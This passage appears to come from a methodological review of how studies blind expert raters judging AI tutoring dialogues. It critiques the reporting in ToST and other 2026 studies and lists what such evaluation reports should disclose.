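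*ToST* has one of the clearer blinding protocols of 2026. Seven experts each rated twenty dialogues from each of five tutoring systems, which appeared in random order under labels such as "System A" and "System B". The protocol doesn't state whether each letter always stood for the same system. If it did, the experts could tell which dialogues came from the same system. They might also have recognized ToST itself, because it encourages students to find more than one solution, but the study doesn't report any guesses by the experts about which system was which.

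Agreement in *ToST* was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of .70 to .76, but the published spread of the ratings is hard to interpret. On one five-point scale, ToST averaged 4.80 with a standard deviation of 0.008. Whole-number ratings with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.4, so 0.008 is probably the standard deviation of a set of averages. Without knowing which averages, readers can't tell how much the experts differed.

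Other studies lose this information in different ways. In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), two annotators compared each pair of unlabeled tutoring replies, and another person settled any disagreements. This produces one answer per pair, but an analyst needs the original disagreements to estimate rater effects. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) comes closer by reporting intraclass correlations for blinded tutors' ratings of replies to students' mistakes, but these describe individual replies rather than their sources.

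### What a report should state

- What raters saw (names, letters or a separate code for each dialogue) and what they knew about AI being involved
- Any editing of the transcripts
- How the organizers assigned raters to dialogues and conditions, and in what order each rater read
- The raters' guesses about the source, including "don't know", next to the rate expected by chance
- The variance components and the standard error in scale points, separately for blinded and named ratings
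- If both kinds of rating exist, the change in each model's average with its interval, and the correlation between the two universe scores
- If any names were false, how the organizers handled consent and debriefing, and how many raters withdrew their data
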